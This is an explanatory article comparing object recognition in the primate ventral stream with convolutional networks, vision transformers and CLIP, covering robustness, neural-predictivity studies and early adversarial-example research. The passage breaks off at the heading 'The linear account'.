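# How human vision and deep networks recognise objects differently, and what this means for robust machine perception

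## The visual brain, the deep network and the meanings of robustness

Object recognition is the ability to tell what an image shows despite changes in position, size, lighting and viewpoint. People do this with a chain of brain areas, while computers now mostly use deep neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple units whose settings are learned from examples. Neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists compare the two, and much of their interest is in robustness, which is how well recognition holds up when an image changes but the object stays the same.

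In September 2026 the German news agency dpa-AFX described one such comparison in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"). Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still easily name a cat or a butterfly from its contour. Most of the networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grille" and "chain mail". *Studie* (2026), from the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, also included Biyu He's comment that today's models are less like humans than people often assume.

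The wrong answers are not random. Chain mail and crossword puzzles are made of small repeated elements, and a network with a fixed list of labels has to output one of them. The crosses determined the label, and the outline had little effect. Yet networks are very good at recognising objects in ordinary photographs. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports that deep networks match people on a variety of visual tasks, but that people tend to rely on shape when shape and texture conflict, while networks depend more on texture. So two systems can agree on what a photograph shows while using different features (image patterns to which a neuron or a network unit responds). Does that difference explain why networks fail on altered images where people do not? If so, can better training or design remove it, or is there a more fundamental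 obstacle?

### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

Light-sensitive cells in the retina turn an image into electrical signals, which travel through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. From there the signals pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). This chain, the ventral stream, supports object recognition in people and other primates.

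Three things change along the visual pathway, the first being what the neurons respond to. According to the summary of the neuroscience in *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026), early areas such as V1 and V2 encode simple properties like orientation and fineness of detail, and information about an object's identity emerges only in later areas such as IT. A V1 neuron may fire strongly for a vertical edge and hardly at all for a horizontal one. An IT neuron may respond to faces, or to a complicated combination of curves and surfaces that has no everyday name.

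Receptive fields also grow from V1 to IT. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can change its response. Near the centre of gaze, a V1 neuron's receptive field covers well under one degree of the visual field (a thumbnail at arm's length covers between one and two degrees). Many IT neurons have receptive fields of ten degrees or more. Each neuron combines signals from many neurons in the area before it, so neurons in later areas respond to a larger part of the image.

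Neurons with wider receptive fields also tolerate more change in an object's position and size. A V1 neuron that is firing in response to an edge may stop if the edge moves slightly, because the edge has left its receptive field. An IT neuron that responds to faces will usually keep firing if a face moves by the same amount or becomes somewhat larger. Recognition needs selectivity as well as tolerance, because a neuron that tolerated every change could not help tell a cat from a dog.

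The first wave of activity, called the feedforward sweep, travels from the retina to IT in roughly a tenth of a second, mostly in one direction. Neurons in later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area send signals to each other, so the response to an image keeps changing after the first wave has arrived. Jozwik and colleagues (2023) describe the brain's representations of objects as unfolding over milliseconds, and note that deep networks do not yet fully account for how they unfold.

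Researchers have long asked how much of recognition depends on the later signals. In the review *Deep Learning*, Serre (2019) treats the success of one-way networks on photographs as computational evidence that rapid categorisation is possible in a single sweep. This is evidence about what a sweep can do in principle, but it leaves open how the brain handles a harder image, such as an object half behind a fence. Many researchers suspect that feedback and sideways connections then help to join fragments of contour and separate the object from its background.

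### How a convolutional network works

Convolutional networks are the networks closest in design to the feedforward sweep. In each layer, they apply one set of small learned filters at every position in the image. According to Serre, the early computational models behind this design came from an attempt to imitate the ventral stream, using a cascade of filtering and local pooling to approximate the gradual build-up of selectivity and tolerance in its neurons.

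A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network applies it by laying the grid over a patch of the image, multiplying each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adding up the products. In one example, every row of a 3 by 3 filter is −1, 0, 1, and pixel brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white.

| Patch under the filter (each row) | Left column × −1 | Middle column × 0 | Right column × 1 | Sum |
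|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to bright edge: 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform white: 1, 1, 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bright to dark edge: 1, 0, 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The filter therefore detects vertical edges that go from dark to bright. A horizontal edge gives 0, because the left and right pixels in each row are equally bright and cancel out. Brightening the whole patch by the same amount doesn't change the response, because the added brightness also cancels out. But the response depends on contrast, so an edge from 0.4 to 0.6 gives only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

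The network slides this filter across the image and records the sum at each position, producing a map of the dark-to-bright vertical edges. If the cat moves ten pixels to the right, so does its part of the map. One layer contains many filters, and each produces its own map.

The network then applies a nonlinearity, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. In the example, the response to the bright-to-dark edge changes from −3 to 0, much as a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Without a nonlinearity, the network's depth would be wasted, because a stack of linear filters is equivalent to one larger linear filter.

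Pooling then summarises small neighbourhoods of each map. In max pooling over a 2 by 2 block, the network keeps only the largest of the four numbers. A block containing 3, 0, 0, 0 becomes 3, and so does a block containing 0, 0, 0, 3, so the edge can shift by a pixel within the block without changing the result. This makes the network more tolerant of changes in position but discards some information about position.

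Researchers disagree about how serious this drawback is. In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), Ali Kayyam of the chip company BrainChip argues that pooling discards the exact spatial relationships that define an object's overall shape, and that convolutional networks will favour texture whatever data they learn from. But the pooled map still records which block held the edge, and later layers can use this coarser layout if training encourages it.

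Later layers apply the same operations to the maps of earlier ones. A unit in the second layer can combine edges into a corner or a stripe, and units in higher layers can combine those into something like an eye or a patch of fur. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer, as they do in the brain. With 3 by 3 filters and no pooling, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5 and one in the third on 7 by 7. Pooling makes them grow much faster. The network then turns the final maps into one score for each category.

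A classic convolutional network has no feedback or sideways connections. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) points out that it also has no operation that explicitly relates patches to one another within a layer. Two distant parts of an object can be related only by a later unit whose receptive field covers both.

### Training, and what ImageNet is

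The network learns its filters from images whose correct labels are known. Its weights start as random numbers. For each image, the network converts its scores into probabilities, and a formula called the loss measures how far these are from the right answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 2.3 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9.

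An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. As this repeats over many images, the labelling error falls, and filters much like the edge detector above appear in the first layer. Serre notes that neuroscientists have long considered backpropagation biologically implausible as a way for brains to learn, though some have proposed more plausible approximations.

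The loss depends only on the labels, not on which features the network uses, so using any pattern that helps tell the training categories apart will lower it. If most boats in the training photographs float on water, the look of water is useful evidence for "boat". A shortcut is a decision rule like this that works on the training images but fails when conditions change.

For over a decade, the standard source of training images was ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. In most research the name means the subset used in an annual competition, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories. The peculiar list of categories includes many breeds of dog, for which the coat is a good clue, as well as chain mail and crossword puzzles, which explains some of the answers to the cross-filled cat.

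Serre records that the lowest error in the ImageNet competition fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 3.5% in 2015, where a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Because human error was estimated at about 5%, many people began to speak of superhuman vision, although Serre warns that the estimate came from a casual measurement. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) criticises such claims more broadly because they often rest on five guesses from a closed list, and because they define the categories inconsistently. The same study still finds that recent models match or exceed human accuracy under more careful conditions. Parity on reasonably clear photographs is therefore a fair starting point, but it is not evidence that the two systems work alike.

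### Vision transformers and image-text models

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A typical one divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network then applies an operation called self-attention. For each token, it calculates how relevant every other token is, then updates the token with a weighted mixture of information from all of them. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) describes attention as a design for capturing both local and long-range relationships. Patches showing a cat's ears and tail can affect one another in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers to connect them. This makes global shape easier to use but does not ensure that the network uses it. Kayyam regards transformers as only a partial remedy, since each patch still enters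 the network as a local fragment.

An image-text model learns from images paired with written descriptions, usually in enormous numbers from the web, rather than from photographs with one label out of 1,000. The best-known example, CLIP, has one network for images and another for text. Training moves their outputs closer together when an image and a description match and further apart when they do not. To classify a picture, a user supplies descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and takes the closest match. The image network can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer. CLIP may therefore differ from an older network in architecture, training data and training task all at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a difference in results.

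### Three kinds of robustness

In vision research, "robustness" has at least three meanings, each with its own test, though people often speak of it as one property.

**Robustness to noise and blur** concerns damage to the image itself. Noise adds random variation to the pixels, and blur averages neighbouring pixels together. The experimenter applies the distortion without regard to the network under test and measures how accuracy falls as the distortion gets stronger.

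**Robustness to distribution shift** is a model's ability to recognise objects in images that differ from those it was trained on. The new images may be clear, but they may be sketches instead of photographs, or show familiar objects from unusual angles or in unfamiliar places. Strictly speaking, noise is also a distribution shift for a network trained only on clean images. Researchers treat the two separately because they can add noise by formula and increase it gradually, but no single parameter controls the change from a photograph to a drawing.

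**Robustness to adversarial perturbation** is robustness to changes chosen to cause an error. The attacker must stay within a perturbation budget, such as changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range. If f(x) is the label the network gives image x, y is the correct label and δ is the change, a noise test measures how often f(x + δ) = y when δ is random. An adversarial test is meant to count the images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget. No one can try every δ, so researchers report robust accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. A better attack can later lower this figure.

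The edge filter shows why passing the noise test is little evidence that a network will pass the adversarial one. Six of the filter's nine weights are not zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε does best by brightening the right column and darkening the left, which raises the response by 6ε. If the same six changes have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical effect is √6 × ε, about 2.4ε. For n weights of equal size, the chosen change has an effect of nε and the random one about √n × ε, so the attacker's advantage is a factor of √n. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and for a single linear unit connected to all of them the factor would be about 388. A deep network is not a single linear unit, so this figure illustrates the mechanism and does not measure any real model. But it shows how a network could train on heavy random noise for a long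 time and almost never meet the one small pattern that would mislead it.

Conversely, a network could resist every perturbation within a budget of 8/255 and still fail in fog or on a sketch. A guarantee within that budget covers only images that lie very close to the original, pixel by pixel, and many harmless changes go much further. Halving the contrast around mid-grey moves a white pixel from 1 to 0.75, about eight times the budget. Sliding a black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along it by the whole brightness range.

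Robustness to distribution shift has different causes from robustness to noise or to carefully chosen changes to the pixels. A network that identifies boats by the water around them may still do so in quite noisy images, because the water is still visible, but fail on a boat in a dry dock. Training on more varied pictures, such as boats in sheds and boats in cartoons, could fix that fault without making the network any less vulnerable to carefully chosen pixel changes.

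Failures in the three kinds of robustness could still share a cause, and reliance on texture is one candidate. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) lists weakness to distortions, vulnerability to adversarial attack, reliance on texture and trouble with simple abstract shapes as separate parts of one misalignment between artificial and human vision. If a single cause lay behind them all, one repair might improve every score, but each score would have to be measured separately to show this. The cross-filled cat, for example, is a distribution shift, because the picture is sharp and free of noise and the crosses are far too conspicuous for any small perturbation budget. A network's failure on it reveals a good deal about its use of shape but, taken alone, very little about how it would handle noise or an attacker.

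## Learned image features and visual neurons, 1959 to 2019

Many neuroscientists regard deep networks as the best available models of the ventral stream, which is surprising if networks and people rely on different features. This view developed over about sixty years, as researchers found that units in artificial networks behaved like neurons that physiologists had recorded, first in V1 and later in V4 and IT.

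### Simple and complex cells

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel spent hours recording from a neuron in a cat's visual cortex without finding a spot of light that made it respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun" as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument. The cell was responding to the edge of the slide rather than the dot, because the edge cast a faint moving line on the retina at an orientation the cell responded to.

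Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, then mapped the receptive fields of such cells in anaesthetised cats. They studied 45 neurons closely, most for several hours each. They shone small spots on the retina and marked where light raised the firing rate (excitatory regions) and where it lowered the rate (inhibitory regions). In the retina these regions form a disc inside a ring, but in the cortex they lay side by side, often as long narrow bands. One neuron responded strongly to an upright slit of light over its excitatory band and not at all to a horizontal slit, which covered more of the inhibitory regions. Light over the whole field had no effect because the regions cancelled each other out, just as uniform white gives zero in the 3 by 3 edge filter.

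Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 neurons into two groups. They called 233 of them simple cells, because a map of each cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions was enough to roughly predict its responses to other shapes. The other 70 were complex cells, whose responses no such map could predict. One complex cell did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across.

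To explain how a complex cell responds to an edge anywhere in its receptive field, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that it receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation but respond at slightly different positions. Wherever an edge with that orientation falls in the larger field, it excites at least one of the simple cells, which then excites the complex cell. They called the scheme tentative. They also speculated that cells at a higher stage could combine signals from complex cells in the same way, and so respond to a whole form regardless of its exact position.

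### The Gabor function

Later researchers wanted a formula for the simple cell's bands. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* credits Jones and Palmer with showing that two-dimensional Gabor functions describe orientation-tuned simple cells well. A Gabor function is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

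Here x and y give a position in the image relative to the centre of the receptive field, and g is the weight at that position. A sets the overall strength. The angle θ sets the orientation through u = x cos θ + y sin θ, the distance measured across the stripes, and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ, the distance along them. The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential is an envelope that makes them fade smoothly away from the centre. σ sets the width of the envelope and γ its elongation. λ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, and φ, the phase, shifts the stripes sideways without moving the envelope.

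With φ = 0, the function has a bright stripe in the middle and a dark one on each side, like the receptive field of a cell that prefers a slit of light. With φ = −90°, the left side is negative and the right side positive, so the function detects an edge that goes from dark to bright. The edge filter with rows of −1, 0, 1 is a crude version of this second case.

Two Gabor filters can also model a complex cell, as Adelson and Bergen proposed in 1985. Suppose the filters' phases differ by 90° and the image is a pattern of stripes with phase ψ that matches their orientation and spacing. One filter then responds with R cos ψ and the other with R sin ψ. Squaring both responses and adding them gives R²(cos² ψ + sin² ψ) = R². Sliding the stripes therefore changes each filter's response but not the sum of the squares. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes this tolerance,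 called spatial phase invariance, as a property that distinguishes complex cells from simple ones.

The Gabor function is only an approximation. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) synthesised the images that most excite individual neurons in mouse V1. Many of these images contained corners and other patterns that no single Gabor function can reproduce.

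### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) describes an artificial network designed to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. The network alternates layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells.

All the S-cells in one group, called a plane, have the same input weights but receive input from different positions, so a plane corresponds to one filter's feature map in a modern convolutional network. The C-cells perform pooling. Each receives signals from a small area of one plane and responds strongly if at least one S-cell there does. S-cells in the next layer respond to combinations of C-cell outputs, and in the last layer every C-cell's receptive field covers the whole input.

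The neocognitron learned without labels. For each image, the S-cells with the largest outputs in their neighbourhoods strengthened the connections that had just been active, and the other cells in their planes changed in the same way. After repeated training, each pattern activated just one C-cell in the last layer. Strengthening the inhibitory input made an S-cell better at telling similar patterns apart but worse at accepting distorted ones, so Fukushima had to balance the two.

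Fukushima acknowledged that some complex cells receive signals directly from the thalamus, which does not fit a strict sequence from simple to complex cells. He also acknowledged that it was unclear how neurons at different positions could keep identical weights. Yamins later defended shared weights as a reasonable approximation in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems*. He argued that the same kinds of pattern occur all over natural images, so neurons that learn separately should end up with similar weights.

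Later convolutional networks kept this arrangement of layers and learned their weights by backpropagation. Fukushima copied the arrangement from physiology, so its likeness to the brain is not evidence of what networks learn. The weights are better evidence because no one copied them from neurons.

### Sparse coding and AlexNet's first layer

The first influential demonstration that learning could produce V1-like filters used no object labels at all. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), asked what patterns best describe small patches of natural photographs if each patch may use only a few of them. Their algorithm minimises a cost with two parts:

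E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢbᵢ)² + β Σ S(aᵢ)

I is the image patch, the bᵢ are the patterns to be learned, and aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in this patch. The first part adds up the squared differences, over all pixels, between the patch and its reconstruction from the patterns. The second part penalises the use of many patterns, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for S is log(1 + a²), which totals about 1.6 for one pattern with an amount of 2 and about 2.8 for four patterns with an amount of 1 each, although the squares of the amounts add up to 4 in both cases. The algorithm finds the best amounts for each patch, adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many patches.

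The patterns start out random and become small edges and stripes at many orientations and scales. Like the receptive fields of simple cells, they are localised, oriented and selective for structure of a particular size. The result depends on the sparseness penalty. In another paper from the same year, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that principal components analysis, which finds the patterns that capture the most variation, does not produce a full set of fields like those of simple cells.

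Sixteen years later, similar filters appeared in AlexNet, a network trained to name objects in images. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and its success in the ImageNet competition made deep learning popular. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels. Although training used no information about V1, many of the filters came to look like Gabor functions with different orientations and stripe widths, and others like blobs of colour.

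AlexNet's edge filters do not show that it and the brain had found the same solution to recognition, because models that were not trained to recognise anything also learn such filters. Sparse coding had already produced them. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* reports units like V1 simple and complex cells in a model that only learned to predict the immediate future of a film from its recent past. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026) found simple-like and complex-like responses again in a version with feedback.

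Edges are common in natural images and describe them compactly, so many different objectives lead to edge filters. Finding such filters in a network is therefore weak evidence about which objective shaped the brain, and even weaker evidence about the later stages. Systems that recognise objects by outline and systems that recognise them by texture both need edges, because edges make up the outline of a cat as well as the rings of chain mail.

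### How to compare a network with later brain areas

For V4 and IT, researchers use neural predictivity, which is how well a linear combination of network units predicts recorded brain responses to new images. Matching filters by eye doesn't work in these areas because many of their neurons respond to patterns that are hard to describe.

1. Show an animal a set of images and record each neuron's firing rate. Feed the same images to the network and record the activations of its units.
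2. Use some of the images to fit a regression for each neuron. The predicted response is r = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where the u's are the unit activations and the w's are the fitted weights.
3. Keep the weights fixed, predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and calculate the share of the variation in the real responses that the prediction explains.
4. Divide this share by the noise ceiling, which is the most that any model could explain. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, and no model of the image can predict that variation.

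If a prediction explains 30% of the variation in a neuron's responses and the noise ceiling is 60%, the neuron's score is 50%. The score for a brain area is usually the median over its neurons.

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) made this the standard test. The team recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques while the monkeys looked at 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. The images showed computer-generated animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables against randomly chosen natural scenes, so the background was unrelated to the object.

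They first compared thousands of small networks with one to three layers. The filter weights were random, and the search varied only 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the range from which the weights came. Networks whose outputs were more useful for categorising the objects also predicted IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among those selected for accuracy, although the selection used no neural data.

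Yamins and colleagues then built a deeper network, optimising it on different objects and backgrounds. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best of the other models. If IT neurons simply signalled the category, any accurate classifier would predict them. To check this, the team tested an imaginary observer that knew every label perfectly. It predicted IT less well than the network did and explained practically nothing in V4, so the network had captured something about the image features themselves. For a few years it seemed that making networks more accurate would also make them better models of the brain, but this trend later reversed among the most accurate networks.

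Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, reached a more cautious conclusion with a different method. They tabulated how differently inferior temporal (IT) cortex responds to each pair of images in a set, made the same table for each model, and correlated the two. This method, representational similarity analysis, can compare a network with the brain without fitting any weights. They tested 37 model representations against brain scans from people and recordings from monkeys.

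AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's labels, matched IT best. Models trained without labels did not group human and animal faces together as IT does, and did not clearly separate animate from inanimate things. But AlexNet did not fully explain the human data, and its categories were less distinct than those in IT. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte closed the gap only after they used the network's features to build new ones that separated animals from other things, faces from non-faces and bodies from non-bodies, and then chose weights to fit the brain data.

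This shows how much the fitted weights can matter. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, describe the problem as a network having the right features in the wrong proportions. Two networks could both contain edge detectors for every orientation, but if most of the detectors in one respond best to vertical edges, the two will differ in which images they represent as similar. Regression hides this difference because it can give some units more weight and others less.

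### The control with untrained networks

A regression on thousands of network units may predict a neuron's responses fairly well even if the units are not very brain-like. Running the same regression on an untrained network, with random weights, shows how much of the prediction accuracy comes from the architecture and the fitting alone.

Storrs and colleagues ran this control on nine architectures, from AlexNet with 8 layers to one with 201. They used brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 images, and tested the fitted models on images and people not used in the fitting. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variation in human IT than untrained ones. Fitting the features to brain data improved the match by 124%. Training therefore matters, but the untrained networks also did fairly well. Storrs and colleagues mention a study by Truzzi and Cusack (2020) in which untrained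 networks did better than trained ones.

Once trained and fitted, all nine architectures predicted IT about equally well. They may all have learned the features that matter, or the test may have been too coarse to tell them apart. If it was too coarse, a high score is weak evidence for any particular design.

The order in which layers match brain areas is further evidence that training matters. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared networks with recordings from macaques. For most trained networks, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the layer that best predicted V1, while in the untrained network the same layer best predicted both. Stacking layers is therefore not enough to make successive layers correspond to successive brain areas.

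### Curves and boundaries between textures

A neural predictivity score is based on a network's units in combination, so it does not reveal what any one unit detects. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied individual units, mostly in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers built in 2014. Storrs and colleagues tested the same network under its other name, GoogLeNet.

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues described a family of units that respond to curved lines, each most strongly at a different orientation. In one of several tests, they gradually rotated artificial curves and found that as one unit's response faded, the next one's rose. Physiologists had already found neurons in V4 that respond most strongly to particular curvatures, so this was another case of a network learning a feature known from the brain.

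High-low frequency detectors were discovered first in an artificial network, which reversed the earlier order of discovery. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found units in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. This contrast often marks the boundary of an object, for instance where a sharply focused bird meets a blurred background. The feature was not familiar from studies of visual neurons, so the finding gave physiologists something new to look for.

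Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. They trained a network to predict the responses of mouse neurons, used it to generate varied images that should all excite the same neuron, and showed them to mice. Some neurons had a receptive field with two parts, one that responded best to a fixed pattern and one that responded to a texture even when it shifted. In natural images that excited these neurons strongly, the border between the two parts tended to follow object boundaries where fine and coarse detail meet. These neurons strongly resemble the units in InceptionV1, but the artificial detectors do not need a fixed pattern on one side. Mouse V1 also differs greatly from the primate ventral stream.

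### Driving neurons with synthetic images

A model can predict a neuron's responses to natural images for the wrong reason. If fur usually comes with rounded outlines in the test images, a unit that detects fur may predict the activity of a neuron that responds to rounded outlines. Synthetic images are a harder test because they can separate features that normally occur together.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, recorded from 107 sites in V4 of three macaques. They fitted a version of AlexNet to the sites' responses to natural images, and the fitted model predicted about 89% of the explainable variation in responses to further natural images. They then worked backwards through the model, adjusting pixels step by step to raise the predicted response of a chosen site, and showed the resulting images to the monkeys. At 68% of the target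 sites, the synthetic images produced higher firing rates than any of the natural images had. On average, the rate was 39% above the natural maximum. They also had some success in raising activity at one site while keeping it low at neighbouring sites, even where the receptive fields overlapped.

These results would be hard to explain if the model had merely picked up accidental correlations. But it accounted for only a little over half of the explainable variation in responses to the synthetic images, compared with 89% for natural ones. A model's score on one kind of image can therefore overstate how well it will predict responses to another.

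In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for images that strongly excite neurons, without using a model of the neuron. A generative network turned lists of numbers into images, which the experimenters showed to macaques while recording from inferotemporal cortex (IT). A genetic algorithm kept the lists that had produced the strongest responses, then mixed and slightly altered them to make a new generation of images. In 25 of 46 experiments, the best evolved images excited the cells significantly more than the best natural images, and the reverse was true in only one. Some of the evolved images looked like parts of faces or bodies, but many combined shapes, colours and textures that matched no recognisable object.

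This experiment supports a weaker claim about networks than Bashivan's does. The generator had learned to reconstruct images from AlexNet's features, so its success suggests that these features can represent the images that IT neurons prefer, but does not show that any unit in AlexNet behaves like an IT neuron.

The 2019 experiments and the earlier comparisons show that researchers can use features in trained networks to predict, and partly control, neurons well beyond V1, but not that the networks use those features to name objects. Suppose half of a network's units respond like IT neurons and the other half respond to fine texture. A regression can predict the neurons perfectly by giving the texture units a weight of zero, even if the network's final layer relies on those units to choose a label. The network would then get a perfect score for neural predictivity while labelling images by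 their texture, for example by classifying a cat shape filled with crosses as a crossword puzzle.

### Perceptual effects in trained networks

Another way to compare the two systems is to test whether networks show known quirks of human perception. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks*, expressed each effect as a comparison of distances, which requires no regression. The distance between two images in a network is the difference between the activations they produce in a layer. For example, people find an object more similar to its left-right mirror image than to its upside-down one. A network shows the same effect if the object's distance to the left-right mirror image is smaller than its distance to the upside-down one.

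The team mainly tested VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, before and after training on ImageNet. The trained network showed the mirror effect and the Thatcher effect, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque but is hard to notice in an upside-down face. Its distances also followed Weber's law, under which a change is easier to notice when it is large relative to the starting value. Nobody trained the network to show these effects, so they are real points of agreement with human vision.

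The trained network lacked other effects found in human vision, most of which concern the structure of objects. Unlike the network, people perceive line drawings of blocks as three-dimensional, treat a partly hidden shape as continuing behind whatever covers it, and divide objects at natural joints.

People also usually notice a change in a figure's overall shape more readily than a change in the small elements that make it up, which psychologists call the global advantage. The untrained network had this advantage too, possibly because coarse patterns survive repeated pooling better than fine ones, but it no longer had it after training on ImageNet.

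## Adversarial examples and their first explanations, 2013 to 2019

Training on ImageNet gives a network some of the quirks of human perception, but also leaves it open to mistakes that look absurd to people. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change to a photograph that was hard to see could make AlexNet give it a completely different label. They called such altered images adversarial examples. Over the next six years researchers proposed several explanations, and the most influential one concerned which features networks use.

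### How Szegedy and colleagues found them

For an image x and a wrong label l, the team looked for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l. An exact solution is very hard to compute for a deep network, so they minimised this quantity instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small. The second term is large when the network gives the wrong label a low probability. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The procedure resembles training, except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights.

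"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that small alterations caused misclassification for every image tested, in all the networks studied. For 64 photographs given to AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper "ostrich".

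Random noise does far less damage than adversarial distortion. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

The team also found that adversarial examples made for one network often mislead another, a property called transfer. They trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images, made adversarial examples for one network, and strengthened the distortion to 0.1. A network of a different size trained on the same half got 98% of these images wrong, and a network trained on the other half got 43% wrong. Random noise of the same strength caused error rates below 3%. With the original, weaker distortions, the two networks' error rates were only 26.2% and 5.9%. Transfer was therefore far from complete, but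 it was too common for adversarial examples to be accidents of a single training run.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limit was 2.75 for the first layer, and multiplying the limits for all eight layers gives nearly 800,000 for the whole network. A small limit would have ruled out adversarial examples, but this result does not prove that they exist. The team suggested that adversarial examples lie in extremely rare pockets scattered among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers, but said they did not know how common the pockets were.

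### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for the opposite kind of error, in which a network labels an image with high confidence but people cannot recognise anything in it. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which altered images at random and kept the highest-scoring one for each category. Altering pixels individually produced images like television static, while altering formulas that calculate a pixel's colour from its position produced regular patterns.

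Fewer than 50 generations produced unrecognisable images that a network trained on MNIST classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to mislead with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was about 22%, although 45 of the 1,000 categories had an image that scored at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the patterned images contained a fragment of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The fragment was often repeated, and removing some of the copies slightly lowered AlexNet's confidence in many of the images. Nguyen and colleagues took this to suggest that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than an object's overall structure. Stitching is enough to tell baseballs from the other 999 categories,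 and the training photographs show few, if any, examples of it without a ball.

The team then retrained the networks with an extra category for "fooling images". After retraining, the ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. But it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the extra category, so it had partly learned the look of the image generator. For MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

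### The linear account

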